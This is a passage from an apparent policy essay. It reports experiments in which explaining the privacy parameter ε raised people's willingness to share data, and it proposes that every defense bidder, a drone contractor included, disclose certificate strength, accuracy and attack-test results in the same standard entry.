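In the privacy experiments, the "gold standard" description did not significantly increase people's willingness to share data, so vague praise may help sellers less than they think. Explaining ε did increase it. Compared with a standard description that left ε out, the odds of sharing were about twice as high with either of the odds-based explanations and nearly four times as high with sample reports. Willingness fell as the protection got weaker. If buyers behave the same way, disclosure will favour contractors with strong certificates over those with weak ones.

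Honest wording would probably hurt the drone's contractor, because the drone's certificate is weak. That is reasonable if the protection is worth little. The program office can still keep the useful part of the incentive by requiring every bidder to fill in the same entry. A bidder with no certificate would write "none" under the share covered and still have to report accuracy, the results of the attack test and the attacks nobody has tried.
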